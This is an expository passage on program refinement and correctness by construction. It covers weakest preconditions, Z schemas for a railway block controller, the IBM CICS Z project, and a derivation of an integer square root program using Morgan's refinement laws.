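# Refinement calculi and correctness-by-construction development: Morgan and Back, Z, B, Event-B and TLA+

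## What refinement means

Refinement is a way of developing programs by starting with a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and replacing it step by step with descriptions closer to running code. Before a step counts as done, the developer proves that the new description satisfies everything the previous one guaranteed. The final program then meets the original specification, which is why the approach is called correctness by construction. Researchers worked out the core of the theory between the late 1960s and the late 1980s, and engineers have since used versions of it in railway, aerospace and security projects.

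The theory needs only a few definitions, which are easiest to learn on the simplest case, a program that starts, changes some variables and stops.

### States, conditions and proofs

A state assigns a value to every variable in a program. If the variables are x and y, one state is x = 3, y = 7. Running the program leads from an initial state to a final one. A condition such as x > 5 is true in some states and false in others. One condition is stronger than another if the first implies the second, so x > 5 is stronger than x > 4. The precondition of part of a program is what its author may assume before that part runs, and the postcondition is what must hold when it ends.

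Tony Hoare's 1969 logic joins these two conditions to a program text in what is now called the Hoare triple, {P} S {Q}. On Hoare's original reading, if P holds and S terminates, then Q holds afterwards. This is partial correctness, as Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock explain in their introductory chapter *Refinement*. A program that loops for ever satisfies every such triple, since it never reaches a final state in which Q could fail. Total correctness, the version that matters below, also requires S to terminate.

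Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, wanted the best possible precondition, where Hoare had settled for one that was good enough. The weakest precondition wp(S, Q) is the condition true in exactly those initial states from which S is certain to terminate in a state satisfying Q. For an assignment the calculation is plain substitution: to find wp(x := E, Q), write E wherever x occurs in Q. So

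wp(x := x + 1, x > 5) = (x + 1 > 5) = (x > 4).

A starting value of 5 becomes 6 and passes, but 4 becomes 5 and fails. The precondition x > 7 would also be safe, but it excludes 5, 6 and 7 unnecessarily. For two statements in sequence, the calculation works backwards from the end: wp(S1; S2, Q) = wp(S1, wp(S2, Q)).

A total-correctness triple with precondition P, program S and postcondition Q holds exactly when P implies wp(S, Q). For example, wp(x := x + 1, x > 5) is x > 4, so to show that x := x + 1 leads from x > 10 to x > 5, one proves that x > 10 implies x > 4. A formula that somebody must prove before a step counts as correct is called a proof obligation, and proving it is called discharging it.

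Reasoning about a loop requires an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, because nobody knows in advance how often the loop will run. Dijkstra's example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers X and Y. The program sets x to X and y to Y and, while they differ, subtracts the smaller from the larger. Starting from 12 and 18, it goes to 12 and 6, then to 6 and 6, and stops. The invariant is that x and y are positive and have the same greatest common divisor as X and Y. When the loop ends, x equals y, so x is the answer. The loop must end because x + y falls with every step and cannot fall for ever; such a quantity is called a variant. Checking an invariant is routine, but Dijkstra thought that finding one took invention, and it still does in most hand derivations.

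The last preliminary is nondeterminism, the freedom a specification gives the implementer to choose among permitted results. For example, if a program must report a position of the largest value in a list, and that value occurs twice, either position is acceptable. The specification assigns no probabilities to the two positions, and whoever uses the result must be ready for either. A choice between S1 and S2 is therefore certain to establish Q only if both S1 and S2 are, so the weakest precondition of the choice for Q is the conjunction of wp(S1, Q) and wp(S2, Q). Dijkstra admitted that he had to overcome "considerable mental resistance" before he took such programs seriously, because on the hardware he was used to, unrepeatable behaviour usually meant a broken machine.

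### The refinement order

A program T refines a program S, written S ⊑ T, if wp(S, Q) implies wp(T, Q) for every postcondition Q. This means T is certain to achieve anything that S is certain to achieve from the same starting state.

Let S be "choose an even number of at least 10" and T be "choose 12". S is guaranteed to establish a condition Q exactly when Q is true of every even number from 10 up, while T only requires Q to be true of 12. The first requirement implies the second, so T refines S. S does not refine T, because T always establishes "the number is 12" and S might not. "Choose 12 or 20" also refines S and leaves some of the choice open. "Choose 11" does not refine S, because S always produces an even number.

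Back and von Wright (1997) prove in *Refinement Calculus* that, under this definition, T refines S if and only if T satisfies every pair of precondition and postcondition that S satisfies, which is exactly what a developer wants from refinement. Feng and Zhou (2025) start from this condition on pairs in *Refinement orders for quantum programs*, which is some evidence that the idea does not depend on the details of ordinary programming languages.

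Refinement means fewer possible outcomes in the cases the specification covers. Cavalcanti and colleagues give the example of an operation that adds an element to a set and reports "Okay", with the precondition that the element is not already there. A refinement may also handle an element that is already present, by leaving the set unchanged and reporting "AlreadyMember". This new behaviour breaks no guarantee, because the original specification gave none for that case. A refinement step can thus narrow the outcomes, widen the range of starting states that the program handles, or do both.

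The refinement order has two extremes. Every program refines a program that guarantees nothing, not even that it will stop. At the other extreme, a specification that must always terminate in a state where "false" is true refines everything, but no code can implement it. Theorists call this specification "miracle", and a developer who arrives at it has made a wrong choice and must go back.

A wrong turn of this kind wastes time but cannot yield a wrong program. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge give the example of a program to swap X and Y. If the developer begins by copying X into Y, the old value of Y is lost. No code refines the remaining task of recovering it, so the development stalls. The refinement order is also unrelated to other aspects of quality, such as speed, so a slow program can refine a specification as well as a fast one. Back and von Wright leave the developer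 to judge whether a step is an improvement.

### Why small steps add up

Transitivity makes the refinement order practical, because a development needs only one local proof per step, comparing each new version with the previous one rather than with the original specification. If wp(S, Q) implies wp(T, Q), and wp(T, Q) implies wp(U, Q), then wp(S, Q) implies wp(U, Q), so S ⊑ T and T ⊑ U give S ⊑ U. For example, "choose an even number of at least 10" is refined by "choose 12 or 20", which is refined by "choose 12", so the last refines the first without a separate proof.

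Transitivity lets developers refine a program in successive steps, and monotonicity lets them refine its parts separately. If T refines S, then replacing S with T inside a larger program refines the larger program. Suppose S chooses an even number of at least 10 and a further statement U then halves it. The weakest precondition of the pair is wp(S, wp(U, Q)). Since T refines S for every postcondition, it does so for wp(U, Q), and the replacement is safe. The definition says "for every Q" because the postcondition a part must achieve depends on the surrounding program. If the part being replaced comes second in the sequence, the argument also needs the fact that strengthening a postcondition never weakens the precondition, which Dijkstra lists among the basic properties of wp. Similar arguments cover branches and loops.

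A team can therefore refine one part without revisiting the rest. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) applies the same reasoning to compilers that translate AI models through a chain of intermediate languages, treating each translation as a separate refinement. However, language designers have to ensure monotonicity. Cavalcanti and colleagues note that it can fail in object-oriented languages, where a refined class need not have the same private attributes as the original, so code that mentions those attributes may no longer work.

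Developers seldom prove a refinement directly from the definition. They apply refinement laws, which are general steps already proved sound, and prove that the side conditions hold. A step that changes the data as well as the instructions also needs a coupling invariant, a formula that links the old data to the new.

### Construction and post-hoc verification

The main alternative is post-hoc verification, which means writing the program first and proving it correct afterwards. Dijkstra (1968) contrasted the two approaches in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness*. His example was a buffer that one process fills and another empties, with a variable n to count its contents. Because Dijkstra introduced n, he knew from the outset which actions could change the buffer. A verifier given the finished program would have to read all of it to check that nothing else touched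 n. His *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* went further and argued that having to prove a program after writing it only adds to the programmer's burden, and that proof and program should instead grow "hand in hand".

The case for post-hoc verification is mostly practical. It works on existing code and lets programmers write as they normally do. In *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming*, Runge, Bordis and colleagues (2022) advocate construction but openly describe its drawbacks. Classic rules introduce one assignment or one loop at a time, and developers must learn these rules on top of the programming language, usually with special tools. Even with construction, errors can surface late, because some side conditions can't be proved until later steps fill in the missing code. To address these problems, they propose a rule that lets a developer write a whole block of statements and prove it all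 at once. The block may be as large as the program, so construction and post-hoc verification differ more in the size of the step than in the kind of proof.

Experimental evidence is limited. In *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification*, Runge, Thüm and colleagues (2020) gave ten students two small tasks: finding the largest element of an array, and computing a quotient and remainder without division. Each student did one task in CorC, a correctness-by-construction tool, and the other in KeY, a post-hoc verifier, and had half an hour for each. CorC uses KeY to check its proof obligations, so the proving power was comparable. With KeY, eight of the ten programs were correct and the students verified two. With CorC, four were correct, three of them verified, and two were unfinished.

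In KeY, nobody succeeded at the first attempt, even with correct code, because the loop invariants were wrong or too weak. In CorC, the students had trouble producing the program, though they rated it the better tool for finding defects. A study of ten people on exercises of under ten lines cannot settle which approach is better, but the results suggest that beginners meet the difficulty earlier with construction. *Scaling Correctness-by-Construction* (Bordis, 2025) reports that in first experiments with small algorithms, CorC gave more efficient proofs than post-hoc verification, but that most applications are still isolated algorithms. This limit applies to deriving code rule by rule, while methods that refine models of whole systems have been used well beyond isolated algorithms.

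### Where the methods came from

Programmers were developing programs stepwise before there was a mathematical theory of it. Dijkstra in the late 1960s and Niklaus Wirth in 1971 described how to write a program from the top down, first describing its parts and later replacing the descriptions with code. Hoare published a logic for programs in 1969 and a way to prove changes of data representation correct in 1972. Ralph-Johan Back's 1978 doctoral thesis combined these ideas using weakest preconditions. It defined the refinement relation and let specifications appear inside programs as if they were statements. According to Back and von Wright, the topic attracted little interest until about 1987, when Joseph Morris and Carroll Morgan began to publish on it. Morgan's specification statement, w:[pre, post], stands for unwritten code that may change only the variables w and must make post true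 if pre holds at the start. His textbook showed how to derive programs from such statements.

Another line of work grew out of describing larger systems. Jean-Raymond Abrial started the specification notation Z in the late 1970s. He then created B, a method for developing a specification into code, which he described in *The B-Book* (1996). His later Event-B models a system as a set of events that change its state. Leslie Lamport studied concurrent programs, many of which should never stop, so a postcondition is of little help. In his language TLA+, from the 1990s, a specification describes whole sequences of states, and a refinement mapping translates the states of a detailed design into those of an abstract one.

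All these methods ask whether the concrete description stays within what the abstract one permits. They differ in what they describe, and so in the work they suit. Z is mainly a language for writing specifications; for development by refinement, the usual choices are these:

| Task | Method | Why it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential code, such as a sorting procedure | Refinement calculus (Back, Morgan) | Laws lead from a specification statement to program text |
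| Safety software, such as a train controller | B | One notation covers specification and implementation, and tools generate the proof obligations |
| A whole system, including equipment and surroundings | Event-B | Events can model the physical world alongside the software |
| A concurrent protocol | TLA+ | Sequences of states capture processes that interleave and need never end |

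## Writing and checking the specification

A refinement proof shows that a program meets its specification, so it won't reveal a mistake in the specification, and the code will contain the same mistake. Z users try to find such mistakes before any code exists by describing the system in set theory and logic and working out what the description implies. In *Using Z*, Woodcock and Davies treat proof as part of writing a specification, much as proof-reading is part of writing a book.

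### Sets, relations and functions

For example, a controller might record which blocks are occupied on a stretch of railway divided into eight blocks, numbered 1 to 8. Block is the set {1, 2, ..., 8}, and ℙ Block is the set of all subsets of Block. The declaration occ : ℙ Block therefore introduces a variable occ whose value is some set of blocks, such as {2, 5}. b ∈ occ means that b is in the set, and b ∉ occ means that it is not. Adding block 3 gives occ ∪ {3}, and removing block 2 gives occ \ {2}.

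A relation is a set of pairs. An air traffic control exercise in Bowen's *The Z Notation* uses a relation to record which sectors of airspace are adjacent. If one sector is adjacent to another, the second must also be adjacent to the first, and no sector may be adjacent to itself. A function is a relation that pairs each item with at most one other. A record of which train stands in which block would be a partial function from blocks to trains. It would be a function because no block may hold two trains, and partial because an empty block has none. The controller only needs to distinguish free blocks from occupied ones, so a set of blocks is enough.

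### States and operations

Z users group declarations and conditions in named boxes called schemas. Declarations go above the dividing line and conditions below it. The whole railway example takes five schemas, one for the state, one for the initial state and one for each operation:

```
┌─ Track ─────────────────
│ occ : ℙ Block
└─────────────────────────

┌─ TrackInit ─────────────
│ Track′
├─────────────────────────
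│ occ′ = ∅
└─────────────────────────

┌─ Enter ─────────────────
│ ΔTrack
│ b? : Block
├─────────────────────────
│ b? ∉ occ
│ occ′ = occ ∪ {b?}
└─────────────────────────

┌─ Leave ─────────────────
│ ΔTrack
│ b? : Block
├─────────────────────────
│ b? ∈ occ
│ occ′ = occ \ {b?}
└─────────────────────────

┌─ Pick ──────────────────
│ ΞTrack
│ b! : Block
├─────────────────────────
│ b! ∉ occ
└─────────────────────────
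```

occ is the value before an operation and occ′ the value after it. ΔTrack brings both into a schema, indicating that the state may change. ΞTrack also brings in both but adds the condition occ′ = occ, so the state does not change. By convention, input names end in a question mark and output names in an exclamation mark. Conditions on separate lines must all hold.

If occ is {2, 5}, Enter with input 3 makes it {2, 3, 5}, Leave with input 2 makes it {5}, and Pick may return 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 or 8.

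### Calculating what the schemas imply

A system needs at least one state in which it can start. For the track, this means proving ∃ Track′ • TrackInit, which Woodcock and Davies call the initialisation theorem. Written out, it is

∃ occ′ : ℙ Block • occ′ = ∅.

The one-point rule simplifies such formulas. If a formula has a "there exists" and includes an equation for the value in question, one can substitute the other side of the equation for that value and drop the "there exists", provided the substituted value belongs to the declared set. Here this leaves ∅ ∈ ℙ Block, which is true because the empty set is a subset of every set. An initial state therefore exists, so the conditions on the state cannot contradict one another.

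An operation's precondition describes the starting states and inputs for which some final state and output satisfy the schema. To calculate it, one puts "there exists" in front of the primed variables and outputs, and simplifies. For Enter, this gives

∃ occ′ : ℙ Block • b? ∉ occ ∧ occ′ = occ ∪ {b?}.

The one-point rule turns this into b? ∉ occ ∧ occ ∪ {b?} ∈ ℙ Block. The second conjunct always holds, since adding a block to a set of blocks gives a set of blocks, so the precondition is b? ∉ occ. The same steps for Leave give b? ∈ occ, and both preconditions were already visible in the schemas.

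With Pick, the calculation finds something new. ΞTrack fixes occ′, which leaves ∃ b! : Block • b! ∉ occ. There is no equation for b! and so nothing to substitute, but the formula says that some block is free, which is the same as occ ≠ Block. Nobody wrote that condition in the schema. Woodcock and Davies recommend keeping the results in a table:

| Operation | Precondition |
|---|---|
| TrackInit | true |
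| Enter | b? ∉ occ |
| Leave | b? ∈ occ |
| Pick | occ ≠ Block |

Invariants can also add preconditions that an operation's text does not show. Suppose one block must always stay free for shunting, and the writer adds #occ ≤ 7 to Track, where # means the number of elements. The text of Enter stays the same, but its final state must now satisfy the invariant, so its precondition becomes b? ∉ occ ∧ #occ ≤ 6. Pick's precondition becomes true, because a free block always exists. Woodcock and Davies give the example of a car park whose exit operation subtracts one from a count that cannot go below zero, so the count must be positive beforehand. If a car has slipped in unobserved, the program may call the operation when the count is zero, and the specification then does not constrain the result.

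In Morgan's specification statement, w:[pre, post], the developer writes the precondition explicitly and must check that it is strong enough. The statement is feasible if, whenever pre holds, some final values of w satisfy post. For example, b:[true, b ∉ occ] is infeasible because no program can find a free block when all eight are occupied. Strengthening the precondition gives b:[occ ≠ Block, b ∉ occ], which is feasible.

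### What to leave open and what to describe

Pick is deliberately nondeterministic because any free block will suit the dispatcher. A program that returns block 1 whenever it is free satisfies the schema, so if the railway wants to spread wear evenly, the specification has to require it.

Errors call for a different decision. As it stands, the specification guarantees nothing if somebody calls Enter for an occupied block, and it is up to the caller to avoid this. The writer can instead define a response, without altering Enter, by combining schemas. Let Success contain only an output r! and the condition r! = okay. Let BlockOccupied contain ΞTrack, the input b?, the output r! and the conditions b? ∈ occ and r! = occupied. Then

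TotalEnter ≙ (Enter ∧ Success) ∨ BlockOccupied

defines an operation for every case. Both connectives merge the declarations; ∧ requires the conditions of both schemas, and ∨ those of at least one. The precondition of a disjunction is the disjunction of the preconditions, here b? ∉ occ ∨ b? ∈ occ, which is always true. (The corresponding rule for ∧ can fail, but it holds here because Success restricts only an output that Enter does not mention.) TotalEnter protects the record against a careless caller. Whether it protects the railway is less clear. A report of a second train in an occupied block may mean a broken sensor or an imminent collision, and leaving the record unchanged may be a poor response to either.

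The writer must decide how much of the environment to describe. The set occ is only the controller's record, and the schemas mention neither trains nor sensors, so they cannot express the most important property, that a block recorded as free is really empty. To state it, the writer would need a second set, for the blocks where trains actually stand, and an assumption about how the sensors connect the two sets.

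More detail lets a specification state more properties but makes it harder to read. Woodcock and Davies compare two maps of the London Underground. The 1908 map followed the twists of the tracks to scale, and passengers struggled to pick out the order of stations. The 1933 diagram dropped the geography and kept the order of stations and the interchanges, which passengers needed. Woodcock and Davies do not intend Z for timing, concurrency or performance, which call for another notation.

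### Faults and the checks that find them

The easiest check is type checking, which rejects slips such as occ ∪ b?, where the writer has left out the braces and so tried to join a set to a number. It misses many errors because Z's types are coarse. Z treats block numbers simply as integers, so a type checker accepts occ′ = {9}, an error that takes a proof to find.

Contradictions usually come from rules that are sensible on their own. Suppose the specification requires at least one of eight blocks to be free, #occ ≤ 7, and a safety engineer then asks for every block to start as occupied until the sensors report. The initialisation theorem now requires 8 ≤ 7, so no program can meet the specification. If the contradiction is inside a single operation, that operation's precondition is false, so it can't be called in any state. Software can help with these checks. Ledru's *Identifying pre-conditions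 with the Z/EVES theorem prover* uses a prover to calculate and simplify preconditions so that developers can identify the ones they need.

These calculations do not expose a specification that is too weak, because a weak specification is easy to satisfy. Suppose Enter required only b? ∈ occ′ instead of giving an equation for occ′. A program that marked all eight blocks as occupied would meet it, and so would one that recorded the new train and erased all the others. The writer can find this fault by trying to prove a test lemma, a property expected to follow from the specification, such as that Enter(b) followed by Leave(b) restores the original set. With the proper Enter, the proof is one line: (occ ∪ {b}) \ {b} = occ, because b was not in occ. With the weak version the proof fails, since Enter(3) on an empty track may mark all eight blocks, and Leave(3) then clears only one. Wee (1993),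 in *Formal Software Development Using Z and the Refinement Calculus*, proves a similar lemma that pushing an item onto a stack of limited size and then popping it restores the original stack, provided the stack was not full.

A model checker can test such a lemma without a proof by trying every case. The track has 2⁸ = 256 states, so with eight possible inputs there are 2,048 cases for Enter, half of which satisfy its precondition. The checker runs through these almost instantly and, if the lemma fails, prints a counterexample. But each extra block doubles the number of states, so engineers check a large network using a version with only a few blocks, which can miss faults that appear only with more.

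Specifying too much is harder to detect. Suppose the writer says that Pick returns the lowest-numbered free block. The specification is consistent, and every expected lemma about free blocks still holds, but the extra condition causes trouble during design. A programmer who stores the set as eight bits can easily scan for the lowest free block, but one who keeps the free blocks in a queue returns the block that has been free longest and cannot prove the design correct, although it would have served the railway just as well. Reviewers can prevent this by asking who needs each condition.

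The last kind of fault is a consistent specification of the wrong thing. Pick leaves occ unchanged, so two dispatchers who call it in turn may both receive block 4. If both then send a train there, the second call of Enter violates its precondition. The specification is adequate if each dispatcher calls Enter before anyone calls Pick again. If the railway expected Pick to reserve the block, the specification is wrong, and no one can discover this by calculating from the schemas alone.

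Animation means running the specification on sample values, ideally in front of people who know the work. It might reveal that the specification doesn't describe what its users need. Z is not executable in general, as Bowen notes, so an animator handles only part of the language. Wee reserves "verification" for formal proof that an implementation satisfies its specification and calls informal checks "validation". Only validation can find this kind of error, which has turned up even in verified systems.

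Reviewing a specification does not need special tools, and formal notation can make the review more precise. In his foreword to Woodcock and Davies, the computer scientist Cliff Jones suggests using proof obligations as mental checks during reviews, even when nobody writes out the proofs, and IBM's experience supports this.

### IBM's CICS project

CICS, the Customer Information Control System, is IBM software that processes transactions for banks, airlines and other large organisations. It dates from 1968, and by the early 1980s its developers at IBM's Hursley laboratory felt they no longer understood it well enough to extend it safely. They had documented it in pseudocode that recorded neither the system's state nor the preconditions of its operations. Hursley brought in Oxford University's Programming Research Group, which was developing Z, and used Z to respecify basic services such as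 the storage manager. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed the developers for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*. IBM's 1989 release contained 268,000 lines of new or changed code, of which 37,000 had full Z specifications and about 11,000 had partial ones.

IBM put the saving at 9% of the release's total development cost, and said that customers reported 60% fewer faults in the code specified in Z than in the rest. The University of Washington's *Z/CICS*, a lecture slide, gives the saving as almost $5.5 million. In 1992 IBM's UK laboratories and Oxford received a Queen's Award for the work. The developers attributed the gains to the more detailed reviews that the Z specifications required, which exposed design errors earlier. They did not attempt refinement because they thought the proofs would take too long, so the project supports the use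 of precise specification but provides little evidence about refinement.

The figures are weak evidence. Craigen and colleagues could not assess the 9% because IBM had not released costs for earlier versions. The number also looks high. The 37,000 lines were about 14% of the new or changed code, so if they would otherwise have cost as much per line as the rest, Z must have removed about two-thirds of their cost. That is possible if these modules were unusually troublesome, but then the comparison of fault rates is also doubtful, because it compares different kinds of code. Finney and Fenton (1996), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of Z*, examined the public documents and concluded that the case study was valuable but that the quantitative claims "have not been substantiated". The developers' account of earlier error detection is plausible, but the percentages are too poorly supported to use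 in a cost estimate.

The survey also found that Z had hardly spread to other parts of IBM, and that Hursley had trouble keeping specifications up to date as the code changed. In another case from the survey, Praxis, a British software company, wrote 350 pages of Z for 37,000 lines of code in a software design toolset. System tests and early use turned up few faults, but the reason was unclear, as in the Hursley case. Craigen and colleagues could not tell whether to credit Z, object-oriented programming or talented staff.

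### Where Z stands

Z has had an ISO/IEC standard since 2002, though many users still follow Mike Spivey's 1989 reference manual, which has its own type checker, fUZZ. Provers such as Z/EVES and ProofPower exist, but Bowen thinks learning to use one well takes longer than an industrial project normally allows. He considers the lack of good tools Z's main weakness and acknowledges that later notations have better support.

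He still recommends Z for general specification and especially for planning tests, because each condition in a schema suggests cases to try. Universities continue to teach it, and the company that grew out of Praxis kept an industrial course, which Bowen taught in shortened form in 2014. The course treats readers and writers of Z separately. Bowen estimates that a good engineer can learn to read Z effectively with a few days' teaching and a week or two of practice, but that learning to write it well takes months or years. Programmers and testers only need to read it, so a large project can manage with a few experienced writers.

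## Deriving a sequential program by refinement laws

Z has no rules for turning a specification into code. By the late 1980s, researchers at Oxford increasingly wanted to develop programs from Z specifications. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) offered a way to do this by adding specifications to Dijkstra's small programming language, rather than adding loops and assignments to Z. A half-finished program mixes ordinary code with specification statements, and the developer replaces these statements one at a time until only code is left.

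### The specification statement and its laws

The variables w in a specification statement w:[pre, post] form its frame. The statement's weakest precondition is

wp(w:[pre, post], Q) = pre ∧ (∀ w • post ⇒ Q).

The first part, pre, guarantees that the statement terminates. We then know only that the final values of w satisfy post, so Q must be true for all such values.

wp(x:[true, x = y], Q) is Q with y substituted for x. This is also the weakest precondition of x := y, so the two statements are equivalent. Adding y to the frame changes the meaning, because x,y:[true, x = y] may copy y into x, copy x into y, or set both to some third value.

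A specification sometimes has to refer to a variable's initial value. One way to do this is with a logical constant, a name that may appear in specifications but not in the final code. If c is a logical constant, x:[x = c, x = c + 1] adds 1 to x, whatever its initial value.

Provided a program S leaves the variables outside w alone, it refines w:[pre, post] exactly when pre implies wp(S, post). These are the main refinement laws:

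| Law | Replacement for w:[pre, post] | Side condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken precondition | w:[pre′, post] | pre ⇒ pre′ |
| Strengthen postcondition | w:[pre, post′] | post′ ⇒ post |
| Assignment | u := E, where u is some or all of w | pre implies post with E in place of u |
| Sequential composition | w:[pre, mid]; w:[mid, post] | None; the developer chooses mid |
| Alternation | if G → w:[pre ∧ G, post] [] H → w:[pre ∧ H, post] fi | pre ⇒ G ∨ H |
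| Iteration | do G → w:[inv ∧ G ∧ V = c, inv ∧ 0 ≤ V < c] od | pre is inv, post is inv ∧ ¬G, V is a whole number and c is a new logical constant |
| Local variable | var x • w,x:[pre, post] | x is a new name |

To prove the assignment law, suppose the weakest precondition of w:[pre, post] with respect to Q holds, so that pre is true and post implies Q for all values of w. By the side condition, post is true with E in place of w. Therefore Q with E in place of w is also true, and this is wp(w := E, Q).

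In the alternation law, G and H are guards, the conditions under which each branch may run. If both are true, either branch may run, so each branch must achieve post. If neither is true, Dijkstra's "if" fails, and the side condition rules this out. In the iteration law, inv is the invariant and V is the variant. The constant c records the value of V at the start of each pass, and the body must end with V less than c but not negative.

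### Deriving an integer square root

Morgan and colleagues illustrate the laws with a problem from Dijkstra, which is to find the whole-number part of a square root. The specification is

r:[N ≥ 0, r² ≤ N ∧ (r + 1)² > N],

where all variables are whole numbers. N is outside the frame, which rules out the cheap solution of setting both N and r to 0.

The plan is to keep a lower bound r and an upper bound q, and to halve the gap between them until they are neighbours. The invariant is

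Inv = 0 ≤ r < q ∧ r² ≤ N ∧ q² > N.

The part about 0 ≤ r < q excludes values such as q = −7, whose square also exceeds 40 but which is no use as an upper bound. The first five steps set up the loop:

1. Local variable. Introduce q, giving r,q:[N ≥ 0, r² ≤ N ∧ (r + 1)² > N]. The obligation is that q is a new name.
2. Strengthen postcondition. Replace the postcondition with Inv ∧ r + 1 = q. The obligation is that this implies r² ≤ N ∧ (r + 1)² > N, which follows on writing r + 1 for q in q² > N.
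3. Sequential composition. With Inv as the middle condition, this gives r,q:[N ≥ 0, Inv] followed by r,q:[Inv, Inv ∧ r + 1 = q]. There is no obligation.
4. Assignment. Refine the first part to r, q := 0, N + 1. The obligation is that N ≥ 0 implies 0 ≤ 0 < N + 1, 0² ≤ N and (N + 1)² > N.
5. Iteration. Refine the second part to a loop with guard r + 1 ≠ q and variant q − r. The precondition and postcondition already have the form the law needs, so there is nothing to prove yet.

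The loop body still has to be written. Its specification is

r,q:[Inv ∧ r + 1 ≠ q ∧ q − r = c, Inv ∧ 0 ≤ q − r < c].

In words, the bounds are not yet neighbours, and the body must bring them closer together without breaking the invariant. Six more steps do this:

6. Local variable. Introduce m for a point between the bounds. The obligation is that m is a new name.
7. Sequential composition. Take Mid = Inv ∧ r < m < q ∧ q − r = c as the middle condition. The first part must now establish Mid, and the second must go from Mid to the body's postcondition. There is no obligation.
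8. Assignment. Refine the first part to m := (r + q) div 2, where div discards any remainder. The obligation is that the midpoint lies strictly between the bounds. Since r < q and r + 1 ≠ q, q is at least r + 2, so the midpoint is at least r + 1. It is below q because r is.
9. Alternation. Split the second part into the cases m² ≤ N and m² > N. The obligation is that one of them always holds, which is obvious.
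10. Assignment. In the first case, use r := m. The obligation is that Mid ∧ m² ≤ N implies 0 ≤ m < q, m² ≤ N, q² > N and 0 ≤ q − m < c. The last part holds because m is greater than r, so q − m is smaller than q − r.
11. Assignment. In the second case, use q := m. The obligation is that Mid ∧ m² > N implies 0 ≤ r < m, r² ≤ N, m² > N and 0 ≤ m − r < c, and the reasoning is the same.

No specification statements remain, and putting the pieces together gives the program:

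```
var q •
  r, q := 0, N + 1;
  do r + 1 ≠ q →
    var m •
      m := (r + q) div 2;
      if m² ≤ N → r := m
      [] m² > N → q := m
      fi
  od
```

For N = 40 it runs as follows:

| r | q | q − r | m | m² | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 41 | 20 | 400 | q := 20 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 100 | q := 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 | r := 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 49 | q := 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 36 | r := 6 |
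| 6 | 7 | 1 | – | – | stop |

The result is 6, since 36 ≤ 40 < 49.

The laws guarantee that the gap shrinks, but not that it halves. In step 8 the developer could have written m := r + 1, which also lies strictly between the bounds, and every later step would still be valid. This version takes seven passes instead of five for N = 40, and 1,001 instead of about 20 for N = 1,000,000.

### Programs as predicate transformers

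Since wp maps each postcondition to a precondition, every statement defines a predicate transformer, a function from conditions to conditions. Back and von Wright identify statements with these functions, which lets them treat code and specifications alike and study refinement algebraically. Under the refinement order, the statements form a complete lattice, meaning that any set of statements, even an infinite one, has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound.

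The greatest lower bound of S and T, written S ⊓ T, is certain to achieve only what both S and T achieve. This is the nondeterministic choice of ordinary specifications, which Back and von Wright call demonic. The least upper bound, S ⊔ T, can achieve whatever either S or T can, as if a helpful agent picked whichever suited the goal. This is angelic choice. In symbols,

wp(S ⊓ T, Q) = wp(S, Q) ∧ wp(T, Q)

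wp(S ⊔ T, Q) = wp(S, Q) ∨ wp(T, Q).

Suppose x starts at 0, S is x := x + 1 and T is x := x + 2. The angelic choice can achieve x = 1 and can also achieve x = 2. The demonic choice guarantees only that x is 1 or 2.

Back and von Wright present a mixture of angelic and demonic choice as a game between an angel and a demon, in which wp describes the starting positions from which the angel can force a win. Refinement can take options away from the demon or give more to the angel. Ordinary programs need only the demon, but the game also covers interactive programs. In one of their examples, a user chooses a number x and a precision e, and the system then returns some x₁ with −e ≤ x − x₁² ≤ e. The user's choice is angelic and the system's is demonic. For a programmer working on the system, the roles are reversed, because the program must work for any number the user picks.

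The lattice also gives recursive procedures a meaning. A recursive procedure is the least solution of an equation in which the procedure appears on both sides, and the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a monotonic function on a complete lattice has such a solution. In *Procedures and Recursion in the Refinement Calculus*, Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock use this result to repair a flaw in Morgan's work. Morgan had treated procedure parameters as global variables and defined parameter passing by substitution, which turned out to be inconsistent. Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock replace his laws with ones that use Back's definitions, and add laws for recursion that require every recursive call to lower a variant. They then rework a program from Morgan's textbook that finds the largest rectangle under a histogram, because no published law had justified several of its steps.

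### Why the theory allows miracles

The miracle, w:[true, false], is at the top of the lattice, and its weakest precondition is true for every Q. Dijkstra had excluded such statements by requiring wp(S, false) = false for every program S. Morgan and colleagues allow them and compare them with negative numbers, which are no use for counting apples but make arithmetic simpler.

One benefit of allowing miracles is that the laws need fewer side conditions. The iteration law accepts any invariant, guard and variant of the right form. If the developer chooses badly, the loop body becomes infeasible for some starting states, and no code can refine it. Without miracles, the law would need an extra condition to exclude such choices, and developers would have to prove it each time they applied the law, even when the step was obviously sound.

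Miracles also make it possible to develop the branches of a program separately. Morgan and colleagues give a meaning to a guarded command G → S standing alone, namely wp(G → S, Q) = (G ⇒ wp(S, Q)). If G is false, this is a miracle. Suppose a variable y may already contain the square root of N from an earlier calculation. Then

y² ≤ N ∧ (y + 1)² > N → r := y

refines the square root specification, although no computer could run it when y holds the wrong value. The opposite guard followed by the loop above refines the same specification, and no computer could run that when y is right. The demonic choice between them refines it too, and always has exactly one branch available. It is an ordinary "if" that reuses the old answer when it can. Their own example is similar, with a function that is hard to calculate but easy to invert.

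The disadvantage, as Morgan and colleagues acknowledge, is that a developer may take longer to notice an unproductive step. The developer can apply the feasibility test from the discussion of specifications at any point.

### How derivations fail

An invariant that is too weak usually leads to an unprovable obligation. Suppose Inv omits q² > N. Step 2 then requires 0 ≤ r < q, r² ≤ N and r + 1 = q to imply (r + 1)² > N, and r = 0, q = 1, N = 40 is a counterexample. A developer who ignored the failed proof could satisfy the new postcondition with r, q := 0, 1, and the program would give 0 as the square root of 40.

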